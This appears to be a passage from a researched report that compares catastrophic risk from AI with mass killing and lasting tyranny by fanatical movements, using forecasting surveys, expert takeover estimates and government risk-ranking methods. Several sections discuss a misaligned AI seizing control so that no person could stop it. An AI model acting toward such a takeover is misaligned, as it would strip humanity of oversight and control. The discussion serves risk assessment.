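Another method is to ask many people and reward them for thinking carefully. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. According to an account by Rose Hadshar and the institute, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13 per cent and of extinction caused by AI at 0.38 per cent. The experts' medians were 12 and 3 per cent. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting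 Existential Risks”* reports that superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 9 per cent, and experts put it at 20 per cent.

Early results do not support trusting the superforecasters over the experts, even though superforecasters are good at prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 of the tournament's questions against what had happened. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and a simple rule that extended existing trends did better than the typical individual. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent. AI did reach that standard, so both groups were badly wrong, the superforecasters more so. People who did well on the short-term questions were neither more nor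 less worried about the long term than people who did badly.

Long discussion does not close the gap either. The Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI examine each other's reasons, and neither side moved much. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were far closer, at 40 per cent for the worried group and 30 per cent for the sceptics, which suggests that much of the disagreement is about timing.

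The newest large survey tries to separate the speed of progress from the danger. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel answered in May and June 2026 under two assumptions. In the slow case, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid case, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's chances of an AI catastrophe, again with more than 10 per cent of people dead within five years:

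| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid case, and about 30 per cent in the slow case. AI's progress in mathematics and programming during 2026 makes the slow case hard to believe, although robots are still far from what the rapid case describes.

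Some surveys do not ask for a probability. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology, 61 per cent thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. This shows how widespread the worry is, but people with thresholds of 1 per cent and 20 per cent could both be among the 61 per cent.

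#### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback and later headed safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, gives much higher figures. In November 2026 he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and no person, not even an American president, could stop them (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). He puts the risk next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). If AI companies take no active steps to prevent a takeover, he puts the risk over three years at close to 50 per cent (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026).

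Christiano also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, unless companies slow down, there is a one-in-three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If this figure and the 10 per cent rest on the same assumptions, he thinks such a system would have roughly a 30 per cent chance of taking over by the end of that year.

The panel's median expert gave only a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030, even with rapid progress. Part of the gap arises because the forecasts concern different outcomes. A takeover might leave most people alive, although Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many would die. The rest is real disagreement. Christiano understands the technology better than nearly anyone on a general panel, and people who expected AI to move slowly have repeatedly been wrong. But his forecast is still one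 person's judgement about something that has never happened. It can at least be checked soon. If companies press ahead and 2029 ends without a takeover, that will count against him, whereas most of today's forecasters won't live to see a forecast for 2100 tested.

### Thorstad's doubts

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks people should put very little trust in any of these numbers. He explained why in *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast. He thinks a forecast combines some truth with random error and the shared bias of the forecaster's community, and that the error grows as the thing being forecast gets harder to predict. When people who read the same forums and talk mostly to each other estimate the chance that humanity will end, he thinks nearly all of the number is error and bias.

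He points out that survey answers vary widely, and that averaging them inflates a tiny risk. If the true chance were one in 100,000 but one respondent in ten answered 10 per cent, the average would be at least 1 per cent. The institute avoids this problem by using medians, but medians don't address his other complaint, that superforecasters have proved themselves on questions about the next year or two, which is poor evidence that they can forecast to the end of the century.

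Thorstad also describes a pattern he calls "regression to the inscrutable". People once feared that asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change or nuclear war would wipe out humanity. Closer study made each of these look unlikely to kill everyone, and people turned to fearing engineered diseases and AI, which are harder to study. He thinks the earlier findings should have lowered the estimates for the remaining risks. His interviewers compare this with checking a book for mistakes. If the first 49 of fifty sentences are true, the last must be false if you already know that one of the fifty is, but otherwise the 49 true sentences are a reason to trust it. The second case is the relevant one here, because nobody knows in advance that a catastrophe will happen this century.

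Thorstad is right that ruling out asteroids is no reason to fear AI. But the main case for fearing AI rests on claims about AI systems themselves, not on ruling out other dangers. The record of forecasts since 2022 also weakens his picture a little, because their errors about AI's abilities were mostly underestimates. Thorstad could fairly answer that winning a mathematics medal is no sign that an AI will kill people.

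Thorstad's doubts apply just as much to the worst political outcome, a million-year dictatorship, which has no more precedent than an AI takeover. He told Pierson and Gibert that he is terrified of what authoritarian governments will do with AI, but he sees no need to bring in dictatorships that last so long. A donor who fully accepted his argument would probably fund work on present-day surveillance or poverty.

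When forecasts are this weak, Thorstad prefers ranges of probabilities, or methods for finding plans that work tolerably in many futures. He is reluctant to give his own number, but when pressed elsewhere he said it would be a couple of orders of magnitude below Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risks this century, or something like one in 600.

### How likely must an AI catastrophe be to match the record?

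A donor may only need to know whether the probability of extinction from AI is above or below the point at which the two dangers are equal. Fanatical actors killed 174 million people in about 225 years, or some 77 million a century. Extinction today would kill about 8 billion, roughly 100 times as many. Counting only deaths, a 1 per cent chance of extinction per century therefore has about the same expected toll as fanatical killing at its historical rate.

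The estimates fall on both sides of that line. The next table covers the 75 years to 2100, for which the historical rate gives 58 million deaths. It counts extinction as 8 billion deaths and any other catastrophe as 800 million. The AI figures are minimums because 800 million is the smallest number of deaths that qualifies as a catastrophe.

| | Chance by 2100 | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Fanatical killing at its historical rate | | 58 million |
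| AI, tournament superforecasters (2022) | 2.13%, including 0.38% for extinction | at least 44 million |
| AI, tournament experts (2022) | 12%, including 3% for extinction | at least 312 million |
| AI, panel experts (2026), slow progress | 2% | at least 16 million |
| AI, panel experts (2026), rapid progress | 10% | at least 80 million |

On Thorstad's estimate of one in 600, AI would cause at most 13 million expected deaths from extinction in a century, well below the historical rate. Christiano's figures imply a rate far above it. He puts the chance of an AI takeover next year alone at 10 per cent. Even if only one takeover in ten killed everyone, the chance of extinction in that year would be 1 per cent, which is the break-even level for a whole century.

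Adjusting for population growth raises the estimate of the political danger. Most of the victims since 1800 died when the world had far fewer people. If we take the 1950 population of 2.5 billion as typical, killing at the same rate per head would now cause about 247 million deaths a century, and the break-even probability would rise to about 3 per cent. Killing may not grow in step with population, though, since a regime mostly kills people within its reach, and the number of such regimes has not grown with the number of people. The heavy tail also raises the estimate. If the true pattern includes a small chance of a billion deaths that happened not to occur in the last 225 years, the historical average is too low, perhaps by half.

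Counting future generations greatly lowers the break-even probability. If extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives, its toll rises to 108 billion and the break-even falls to 0.07 per cent, or about one in 1,400. Even Thorstad's figure could exceed that, depending on how much of it he would assign to AI. But for a donor who counts future lives, the most important political danger is a permanent tyranny.

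### The chance of a tyranny that lasts

Stephen Clare, who wrote the article on stable totalitarianism for 80,000 Hours, estimates its probability over roughly the next century in three steps:

1. Technology, above all AI, makes it possible to entrench a regime permanently (25 per cent).
2. A leader or group tries to do so (25 per cent).
3. The attempt succeeds (5 per cent).

The product is 0.31 per cent, or about one in 320. An earlier version of the article put it at about one in 30,000, almost a hundred times lower. A change that large in one author's estimate shows how loosely constrained these numbers are. Someone who prefers 50, 50 and 20 per cent gets 5 per cent, while someone who prefers 10, 10 and 1 per cent gets 0.01 per cent.

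Two of Clare's figures may be too low. AI has advanced quickly since he wrote, and raising the probability of the first step to 75 per cent would bring the total to 0.9 per cent. His figure for the third step is low because he assumes that most other countries would resist anyone trying to become a permanent dictator, but autocracies often help one another, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1930s. The estimate also depends on whether it counts only regimes that rule the world or also those that lock themselves in permanently over one large country, which are much more likely. Clare's article discusses both.

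Caplan's 5 per cent for a world totalitarian government, quoted on Econlib, looks about sixteen times higher than Clare's estimate, but it covers the next thousand years. If the risk is the same in every century, the chance of avoiding such a regime for ten centuries is the chance of avoiding it for one, multiplied by itself ten times:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.005

Caplan's estimate is therefore about 0.5 per cent a century, close to Clare's 0.3 per cent. People who compare forecasts without checking the period each one covers can easily see a disagreement that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

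The agreement between the two guesses is weaker evidence than it seems. Caplan meant a world government that lasts at least a thousand years, while Clare's regime need not govern the world. A constant rate is also a strange assumption if AI is what makes permanent rule possible, because most of the risk would then fall in the century when AI arrives. Clare also cites Caplan's figure, so the two guesses may not be independent.

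The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel about a much earlier stage. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Most authoritarian states never become totalitarian, let alone permanent, so this forecast is little direct evidence about Clare's third step. But it suggests that people who want to entrench themselves would have more countries in which to try.

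If permanent tyranny would destroy half the future's value, a donor who measures harm by the share of humanity's future lost would treat Clare's 0.31 per cent as equivalent to a 0.16 per cent chance of extinction. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.38 per cent, more than double that, and the experts put it at 3 per cent, about nineteen times as much. If Clare's first step is raised to 75 per cent, however, the tyranny counts as 0.47 per cent, which is higher than the superforecasters' figure for AI.

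### Ranking with ranges instead of single numbers

Each of these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten, so a range is more honest than a single number. If the ranges for two dangers do not overlap, it is clear which is more likely. If they do overlap, it may still be possible to rank the dangers, for either of two reasons.

Two dangers can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap, because the same unknown may drive both. Suppose that with slow AI progress the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 per cent and the chance of a lasting tyranny is 0.5 per cent, and that with rapid progress they are 10 and 3 per cent. The ranges, 2 to 10 and 0.5 to 3, overlap. But the catastrophe is likelier in both cases, so a donor can call it likelier without knowing how fast AI will improve. It would be a mistake to compare the chance of catastrophe under slow progress with the chance of tyranny under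 rapid progress. The last comparison with the superforecasters contains the same mistake, because anyone who raises Clare's first step to allow for faster AI should also raise the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

The other is that a donor may find some parts of a range more believable than others. Take the worried and sceptical groups who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20 and 0.12 per cent. The break-even of 1 per cent lies between them, which seems to leave the matter open. But a donor who thinks there is one chance in ten that the worried group is right, and nine in ten that the sceptics are, should use 2.1 per cent:

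0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12% ≈ 2.1%

Even a 5 per cent chance that the worried group is right is more than enough to bring the average above 1 per cent. (This treats every existential catastrophe as extinction, which overstates the deaths if some would leave people alive.) Thorstad would object that the donor has let the most alarming guess decide the result, and that the weight of one in ten is itself a guess. That objection is fair when someone picks weights because they feel modest. But to ignore the worried group entirely, a donor has to be more than 95 per cent sure that it is wrong, and the sceptics' record on AI progress gives little support for that much confidence.

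A donor who rejects all such weights, and who sees no common cause behind the ranges, often cannot rank the dangers. If the chance of an AI catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.12 to 20 per cent, and the chance of a lasting tyranny anywhere from 0.01 to 5 per cent, either could be many times more likely than the other. Better forecasts of how fast AI will improve might not help much, since they would probably move both ranges in the same direction. Evidence about whether developers can control their systems' goals would help more, because a misaligned AI could take over only if developers fail at this, while a dictator who plans to rule through AI needs someone to succeed.

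## How do governments rank unlike hazards, and are the rankings reliable?

Government agencies often have to rank dangers that differ in kind, usually with incomplete data, and researchers have tested some of the agencies' methods. Much of this work began at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which divides one budget among problems that cause cancer, kill fish or spoil a view.

### The EPA studies and "worst things first"

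In 1986 and 1987, about 75 managers and experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency compared 31 environmental problems for a report called *Unfinished Business*. According to *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987), four groups each ranked the problems by one type of harm: cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, or "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damaged materials. Nobody tried to combine the four rankings.

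No problem ranked high on all four lists or low on all four. Indoor radon, a radioactive gas, ranked high for cancer and other illness but low for ecosystems and welfare, while global warming did the reverse. Whether radon was worse than global warming therefore depended on how much weight someone gave to health, which the experts did not specify.

The experts had less evidence than they had hoped for. They had fairly good data on about 30 toxic air pollutants, but hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might also have been dangerous. The 30 could have been the worst, since EPA may have studied the worst first, or they could have been a small part of a much larger problem. The experts had to guess which. Morgenstern describes the whole project as expert opinion rather than objective analysis.

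EPA's spending matched opinion polls better than it matched the experts' rankings. The agency put a lot of effort into hazardous waste sites, which worried the public but which the experts considered a medium or low risk. It did little about indoor air pollution, which worried the experts much more than the public. The experts ranked only the risk that remained under existing controls, so this mismatch does not prove that EPA was wasting money. Water pollution from factories looked small partly because EPA had spent years controlling it. Similarly, a violent movement may kill few people because the police watch it closely, so a low rank alone is not a good reason to stop watching it.

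EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), a review by 39 scientists, engineers and managers, recommended that the agency focus on its best opportunities to reduce risk, which are not always the biggest risks. The reviewers also wanted EPA to give as much weight to ecosystems as to human health, a value judgement that toxicology cannot settle.

In 1991 the editor of *EPA Journal* (1991) asked whether Congress and the EPA should use comparative risk as their yardstick, and whether the science was good enough. Supporters and critics debated this at a 1992 conference in Annapolis, and Finkel and Golding (1994) collected the papers in *Worst Things First?* Some critics thought that gathering data for a ranking would delay action on obvious problems. In the chapter "Unequal Environmental Protection", Bullard (1994) called for environmental justice to play a part in the decisions. A national ranking can easily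 miss injustice, because a factory that poisons one poor neighbourhood adds little to a national total. A movement that wants to kill a small minority would also add little.

These are good objections to following a ranking mechanically, but weaker ones to making a ranking at all. An agency that refuses to rank its problems still has to divide its budget, and that division implies a ranking nobody has defended.

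### The Carnegie Mellon method

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh tried to make these exercises more systematic. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, complained that earlier projects had described risks in widely varying ways and that nobody had checked whether the results were valid or reproducible. Their method, with the steps in the order that later workshops used, works like this:

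1. Experts sort the hazards into categories.
2. They choose attributes that matter for all of them, such as deaths per year.
3. They write a summary sheet for each hazard, always in the same format.
4. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the hazards alone.
5. Participants say how much each attribute matters to them. The organisers compute the ranking that these answers imply, and participants compare it with their own.
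6. Participants discuss the hazards and agree on a group ranking. Each then gives a final ranking in private, which may differ from the group's.

The fifth step checks consistency. Suppose a participant ranks food poisoning above bus crashes but says deaths should count for 60 per cent and illness for 40. If bus crashes score 80 for deaths and 20 for illness, their total is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56. If food poisoning scores 10 and 100, its total is 46. These weights put bus crashes first, so the participant should change either the weights or the original ranking, unless they care about something the attributes leave out.

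*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks to pupils at an imaginary middle school. Florig and co-authors had prepared sheets on 22 such risks. The managers' direct rankings agreed reasonably well with the computed ones, both for individuals and for groups. The average correlation between two managers' rankings rose from 0.59 at the start to 0.86 at the end, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

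The managers often agreed on the ranking even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. This can happen when one hazard is worse than another in most respects, because nearly any set of weights then gives the same order. Such agreement is less likely for AI and political movements, since one may threaten more deaths and the other more cruelty or loss of freedom. The managers were also less consistent, and agreed less with each other, on a set of high-variance risks. An AI takeover would be an extreme case of a risk whose size is uncertain.

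Consistency is also a limited test of accuracy. All 218 managers worked from the same sheets, so a mistake in a sheet could lead them all to the same wrong answer.

### Terrorism against natural disasters

The US Department of Homeland Security deals with both terrorists and hurricanes, so its problem is closer to comparing movements with AI. In *Assessing Homeland Security Risks*, Lundberg and Willis (2015) used public sources to describe ten hazards with a standard set of 17 attributes, including deaths in an average year, deaths in the worst single event, psychological harm, and whether people or nature caused the hazard.

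Twenty-six members of the public ranked the ten hazards in autumn 2012 at three workshops, one in Pittsburgh and two in Santa Monica, California. Each person spent five or six hours on the task and received $100.

| Hazard | Average final order | Order by expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza | 1 | 1 |
| Hurricanes | 2 | joint 4 |
| Earthquakes | 3 | 3 |
| Tornadoes | 4 | joint 4 |
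| Terrorist nuclear explosion | 5 | 2 |
| Terrorist bombings | 6 | 7 |
| Toxic chemical accidents | 7 | 8 |
| Oil spills | 8 | 9 |
| Anthrax attacks | 9 | 6 |
| Cyber-attacks on infrastructure | 10 | 10 |

The volunteers ranked all four natural hazards above all four kinds of attack, even though people usually find deliberate attacks more frightening. In one of its strategy reviews, the department focused more on terrorism, which accounted for four of the six main threats and trends, while only one concerned natural disasters. But 26 volunteers, most of whom answered online advertisements, can't represent the country's views.

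Agreement within the groups grew during the day. The average correlation between two people's rankings rose from 0.29 to 0.77 in the first group and from 0.15 to 0.54 in the third. The second group's rise was smaller and could easily be due to chance. Participants may have learned from the sheets and from each other, or they may have given in to the group. They said they felt free to disagree, but their final private rankings were closer to the group's ranking than to their own first attempts, which is consistent with either explanation.

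The nuclear explosion divided the participants most. One group ranked it first, another third and another sixth. Some argued that only a government had ever used a nuclear weapon, while others expected terrorists to get one eventually. All of them had read the same sheet and talked for hours, but they still disagreed about the probability of something that had never happened. Participants in a workshop on AI takeover would probably disagree in a similar way.

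The participants put cyber-attacks at the bottom of the list in 2012, years before AI systems could find and exploit software flaws. That ranking is out of date, and a new sheet would have to account for these abilities.

Lundberg and Willis (2019), in *Examining the effectiveness of risk elicitations*, compared rankings from the deliberative method with those from a nationally representative survey by RAND, a research institute, that relied on quicker, more intuitive answers. They concluded that deliberation produced better-informed rankings with less evidence of bias. This is encouraging, but people who volunteer for a long workshop may already differ from survey respondents. Better-informed rankings are also only as reliable as the information behind them, and for AI much of that information would be disputed forecasts.

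### How much worse is first than second?

A ranking doesn't show how far apart the hazards are. Three hazards with expected losses of 100, 95 and 2 would be ranked in the same order as three with expected losses of 100, 5 and 2, but the second-ranked hazard deserves nearly as much attention as the top one only if its expected loss is 95.

*Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (Susel, Lasley and colleagues, 2016) describes how the Department of Homeland Security faced this problem when it wanted to know which cross-border threats stood out from a list that included terrorism, drug smuggling and invasive species. Susel and colleagues added a step to the deliberative method that turned the ranking into a ratio scale, on which a hazard scoring 100 is twice as great a risk as one scoring 50.

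This works well if people can judge how many times worse one hazard is than another. Someone who can't decide whether an AI disaster or a tyranny is worse is unlikely to know the ratio, so it might be better to ask for a range than a precise score.

### The category problem

Before ranking hazards, someone has to decide what counts as one hazard. Suppose AI has an expected loss of 100: 30 from loss of control, 25 from cyber-attacks, 20 from engineered diseases, 15 from a gradual loss of human influence and 10 from accidents. Suppose extremism has an expected loss of 60: 25 from religious extremists, 20 from the far right and 15 from the far left.

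| How the list is divided | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Five AI entries, one for extremism | Extremism (60) | Loss of control of AI (30) |
| One AI entry, three for extremism | AI (100) | Religious extremism (25) |

The expected losses are the same in both rows, yet a newspaper could report the first as "extremism is the top threat" and the second as "AI is the top threat". A reader who has the scores can undo this effect by adding up the entries, but a reader who has only the order can't, because ranks can't be meaningfully added.

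Adding risks together also gives the wrong total if the categories overlap. EPA's experts did not know whether poison that leaked from a waste site into drinking water belonged under waste, water or both. An apocalyptic sect that used AI to design a disease would raise the same question, and counting the case under both AI and extremism would count its victims twice.

Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000), in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, accept that choosing categories involves value judgements that can affect the ranking. They suggest that most organisations start with the events that start the harm, or with what enters the environment, then try several schemes and adjust. If we categorise by starting event, the sect's attack belongs under extremism because the sect began it. This rule is sensible, but it would move much of the misuse of AI out of the AI category and make AI look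 safer. A donor could rank the hazards under two or three schemes and trust only the results that stay the same.

### Where the UK register puts AI and extremism

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a government security assessment, and *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the method. Officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each of 95 risks, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. Panels of outside experts challenge their work, and officials then score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A pandemic from an unknown germ, for example, scores 4 for likelihood (a 5 to 25 per cent chance) and 5 for impact.

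This grid includes terrorist attacks in public places and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The 2026 edition adds an entry on interference in democracy, which includes attacks on election infrastructure and intimidation of candidates or voters, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. AI has no entry of its own. The grid covers sudden emergencies, and the government considers AI a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually wears down security, the economy or people's way of life. Officials do consider how AI could worsen sudden emergencies, for instance by making cyber-attacks faster and easier to launch.

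The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 long-term risks in seven themes. It has chapters on both AI and changes in terrorism, but the government also treats terrorism as an emergency. Treating AI only as a trend suits a gradual loss of human influence better than a sudden takeover. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the previous edition already mentioned AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department has a separate register for the full range of AI risks.

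A donor therefore can't learn from the public register whether officials think AI is more dangerous than terrorism. Adding AI to the grid would help only a little, because impact scores stop at 5. A failure of the drinking-water supply already scores 5 in the 2026 edition, and human extinction could not score higher.

A terrorist attack and an accident with the same likelihood score could have quite different chances of happening next year, because officials assess malicious risks over two years and other risks over five. A 5 per cent chance over two years is about 2.5 per cent a year, but over five years it is only about 1 per cent a year.

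### What the World Economic Forum's respondents worry about

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) uses a survey instead of worked-out scenarios. The Forum, best known for its annual meeting in Davos, collected answers from academics, business people, officials and others in its network in August and September 2025, and used 1,302 of them. One question asked people to pick, from 33 risks, the one most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. Another asked them to rate the likely severity of each risk from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten, and the Forum averaged the ratings. The *Global Risks Report 2026* gives these ranks:

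| Risk | Crisis in 2026 (share choosing it) | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8th (4%) | 30th | 5th |
| Societal polarisation | 4th (7%) | 3rd | 9th |
| War involving states | 2nd (14%) | 5th | 12th |
| Erosion of human rights or civic freedoms | 7th (4%) | 8th | 16th |
| Violence within a state | 31st (under 1%) | 25th | 30th |

AI's rank depends heavily on what respondents are asked. It came eighth for 2026 because about 50 people chose it, whereas the severity ranking also includes ratings from people who thought AI would do little harm within two years. A danger that alarms a small minority can therefore rank high on the first question and low on the second. An average doesn't show this kind of split, since five ratings of 1 and five of 7 give the same average as ten ratings of 4.

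None of the 33 entries is called extremism, terrorism or totalitarianism. The report mentions extremist movements in its discussion of polarisation, but a respondent who feared a fanatical regime would have had to divide that concern among polarisation, civil violence, censorship and lost freedoms. Concern about AI could also be divided, since misinformation and cyber insecurity were separate entries, ranked second and sixth over two years. Because both dangers are split across several entries, the ranks of 5th for AI and 9th for polarisation are a poor guide to which is worse.

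The survey is good evidence of what well-connected people worried about in late summer 2025, but weak evidence of how large the risks are. The Forum gave respondents no common probability estimate or scenario, and it accepted answers completed in as little as two minutes. Respondents also answered before most of the AI progress of 2026. The British government separates worry from assessment more clearly by publishing its *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness* (2026) apart from its risk register.

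### A summary sheet for AI and for a movement

A shortened Carnegie Mellon sheet shows how much information a group would have when ranking an AI takeover against mass killing by fanatics.

| Attribute | Takeover by a misaligned AI | Mass killing by a fanatical movement or regime |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per year | None so far; forecasts imply about 130,000 to 21 million | About 770,000 since 1800 |
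| Most deaths in one event | None so far; could be everyone | More than 40 million, in the Second World War |
| Severe injuries per year | Unknown | No full count |
| Economic damage | Unknown | Very large in some cases, such as North Korea |
| People living without freedom | Unknown, even if most people survive | 26 million in North Korea alone |
| Human intention to harm | Usually none | Usually present |
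| Can individuals avoid it? | Probably not | Sometimes, by fleeing or conforming |
| Scientific understanding | Poor | Moderate |

The forecast range for AI comes from two groups, one sceptical and one worried, which put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 and 20 per cent respectively. The calculation spreads the expected deaths over 75 years and treats every such catastrophe as killing all 8 billion people. The forecasts also cover AI catastrophes other than takeovers, so even this cell is a rough fit. The table adds a row on freedom because the homeland security sheets covered disruption of government services but not loss of liberty.

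The participants in the homeland security workshops cared most about deaths in the worst event, deaths in an average year and severe injuries. They cared much less about how well scientists understood a hazard. For AI, there are only forecasts, or no estimates at all, for the measures that people care about most.

The movement column describes fanatical killing in general, which makes it look more solid than the AI column. For a particular group that has never killed anyone, such as a new far-right party, a revolutionary cell or an apocalyptic sect, the first two rows would contain "none so far" and a guess, as they do for AI. The group's supporters would also dispute the sheet's description of its aims, a problem EPA did not have when it ranked radon.

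If several groups used these sheets, their rankings would probably vary at least as much as the rankings of nuclear terrorism did. A donor who ran these workshops should therefore look at how much the groups disagreed and why, as well as the average rankings.

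## Does fear of AI crowd out concern about political dangers?

In the 1980s, the EPA's spending matched opinion polls more closely than its own experts' rankings of risks. Where other agencies do the same, public fear influences which dangers they tackle. Some critics of AI warnings think that talk of human extinction draws concern away from more immediate dangers, including political ones such as surveillance and propaganda.

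### What makes a danger frightening

*Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) describes a study in which Americans learned that car accidents killed 50,000 people a year and then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. They guessed that accidents killed about as many people as diseases, although diseases killed some 15 times as many. They also wrongly thought that murder killed more people than diabetes. Slovic and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging something to be common if examples come easily to mind. Murders come to mind easily because they make the news, which deaths from diabetes rarely do.

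Fear doesn't simply follow these estimates, either. When the same psychologists asked students to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, the students put nuclear power first, even though they guessed that it killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. Experts put it 20th. People tend to see a hazard as riskier if they dread it, if it could kill many people at once or threaten future generations, or if it is new or poorly understood. Slovic and colleagues consider these views reasonable and think ordinary people have a richer idea of risk than most technical experts do.

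On this account, people should strongly fear an AI takeover, even though it has killed nobody so far, because it could kill everyone and even the engineers who build AI systems do not fully understand them. The availability heuristic should weaken that fear, because nobody can remember a takeover, although films make one easy to imagine. Among political dangers, most people will probably fear a bombing more than a government that slowly fills the courts with its friends, even if the government could do more harm, because a bombing is easier to remember and picture.

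### Supporters and opponents see different dangers

How dangerous a movement looks also depends on whether the observer sympathises with it. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues showed about 200 Americans the same video of a demonstration. They told half the viewers that the protesters opposed abortion and were outside a clinic, and the rest that the protesters opposed the ban on openly gay soldiers and were outside a military recruitment centre. Viewers who disliked the supposed cause were more likely to report that the protesters had blocked or threatened people. Supporters and opponents of a movement may therefore disagree about what its members did, as well as whether it was right.

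Polls show a similar split over democracy. In June 2026 Ipsos (2026) asked 1,262 Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Threats to democratic values and norms were chosen by 24 per cent of Democrats and 5 per cent of Republicans. A Republican was president at the time, and the gap might well shrink or reverse under a Democrat.

Liberals and conservatives used to be about equally worried about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. In another poll that month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats but 29 per cent of Republicans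 called the risks of AI very serious.

In data from October 2025, the research group Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. Its measure of concern combined 16 worries, which could hide a political gap on one of them, or the gap may have opened mostly in 2026. If the gap lasts, people will increasingly judge AI as they judge a movement, by which side is worried about it.

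### Polls that list AI beside political threats

Kekst CNC's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. For this poll, commissioned by the Munich Security Conference, pollsters questioned 11,099 adults in November 2025 about 32 risks. The respondents lived in the G7 countries, Brazil, China, India and South Africa. The main question was "How great a risk do the following things pose to your country?", with answers from 0 to 10. Others asked how bad the damage would be, how soon it might come, whether the risk was growing and how well prepared the country was. Each risk's score combines all five answers. In the G7 countries, AI and the main political threats ranked as follows:

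| Risk | Rank out of 32 | Change since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation campaigns from enemies | 3 | up 9 |
| Radical Islamic terrorism | 11 | down 2 |
| Political polarisation | 13 | up 3 |
| Autonomous robots or AI | 17 | up 12 |
| Rapid change to the country's culture | 19 | up 9 |
| Civil war or political violence | 21 | up 4 |
| Breakdown of democracy | 22 | up 5 |
| Right-wing terrorism | 27 | down 3 |

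Some political threats rank above AI and some below. In the United States, polarisation ranked first of the 32 risks. The AI entry is vague, since respondents could have been thinking of armed drones, lost jobs or extinction. The list includes Islamic and right-wing terrorism but not left-wing terrorism, so respondents who feared the far left had to express that fear under another heading.

*The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (Chapman University, 2025) asked 1,015 American adults how afraid they were of 67 things. Corrupt government officials came first, with 69.1 per cent afraid or very afraid. AI replacing people at work frightened 49.2 per cent, almost as many as a terrorist attack (49.9 per cent). Fewer people feared widespread civil unrest (45.3 per cent) or a violent overthrow of the government (36.1 per cent). The AI question was about jobs, so these figures are weak evidence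 about fear of an AI catastrophe.

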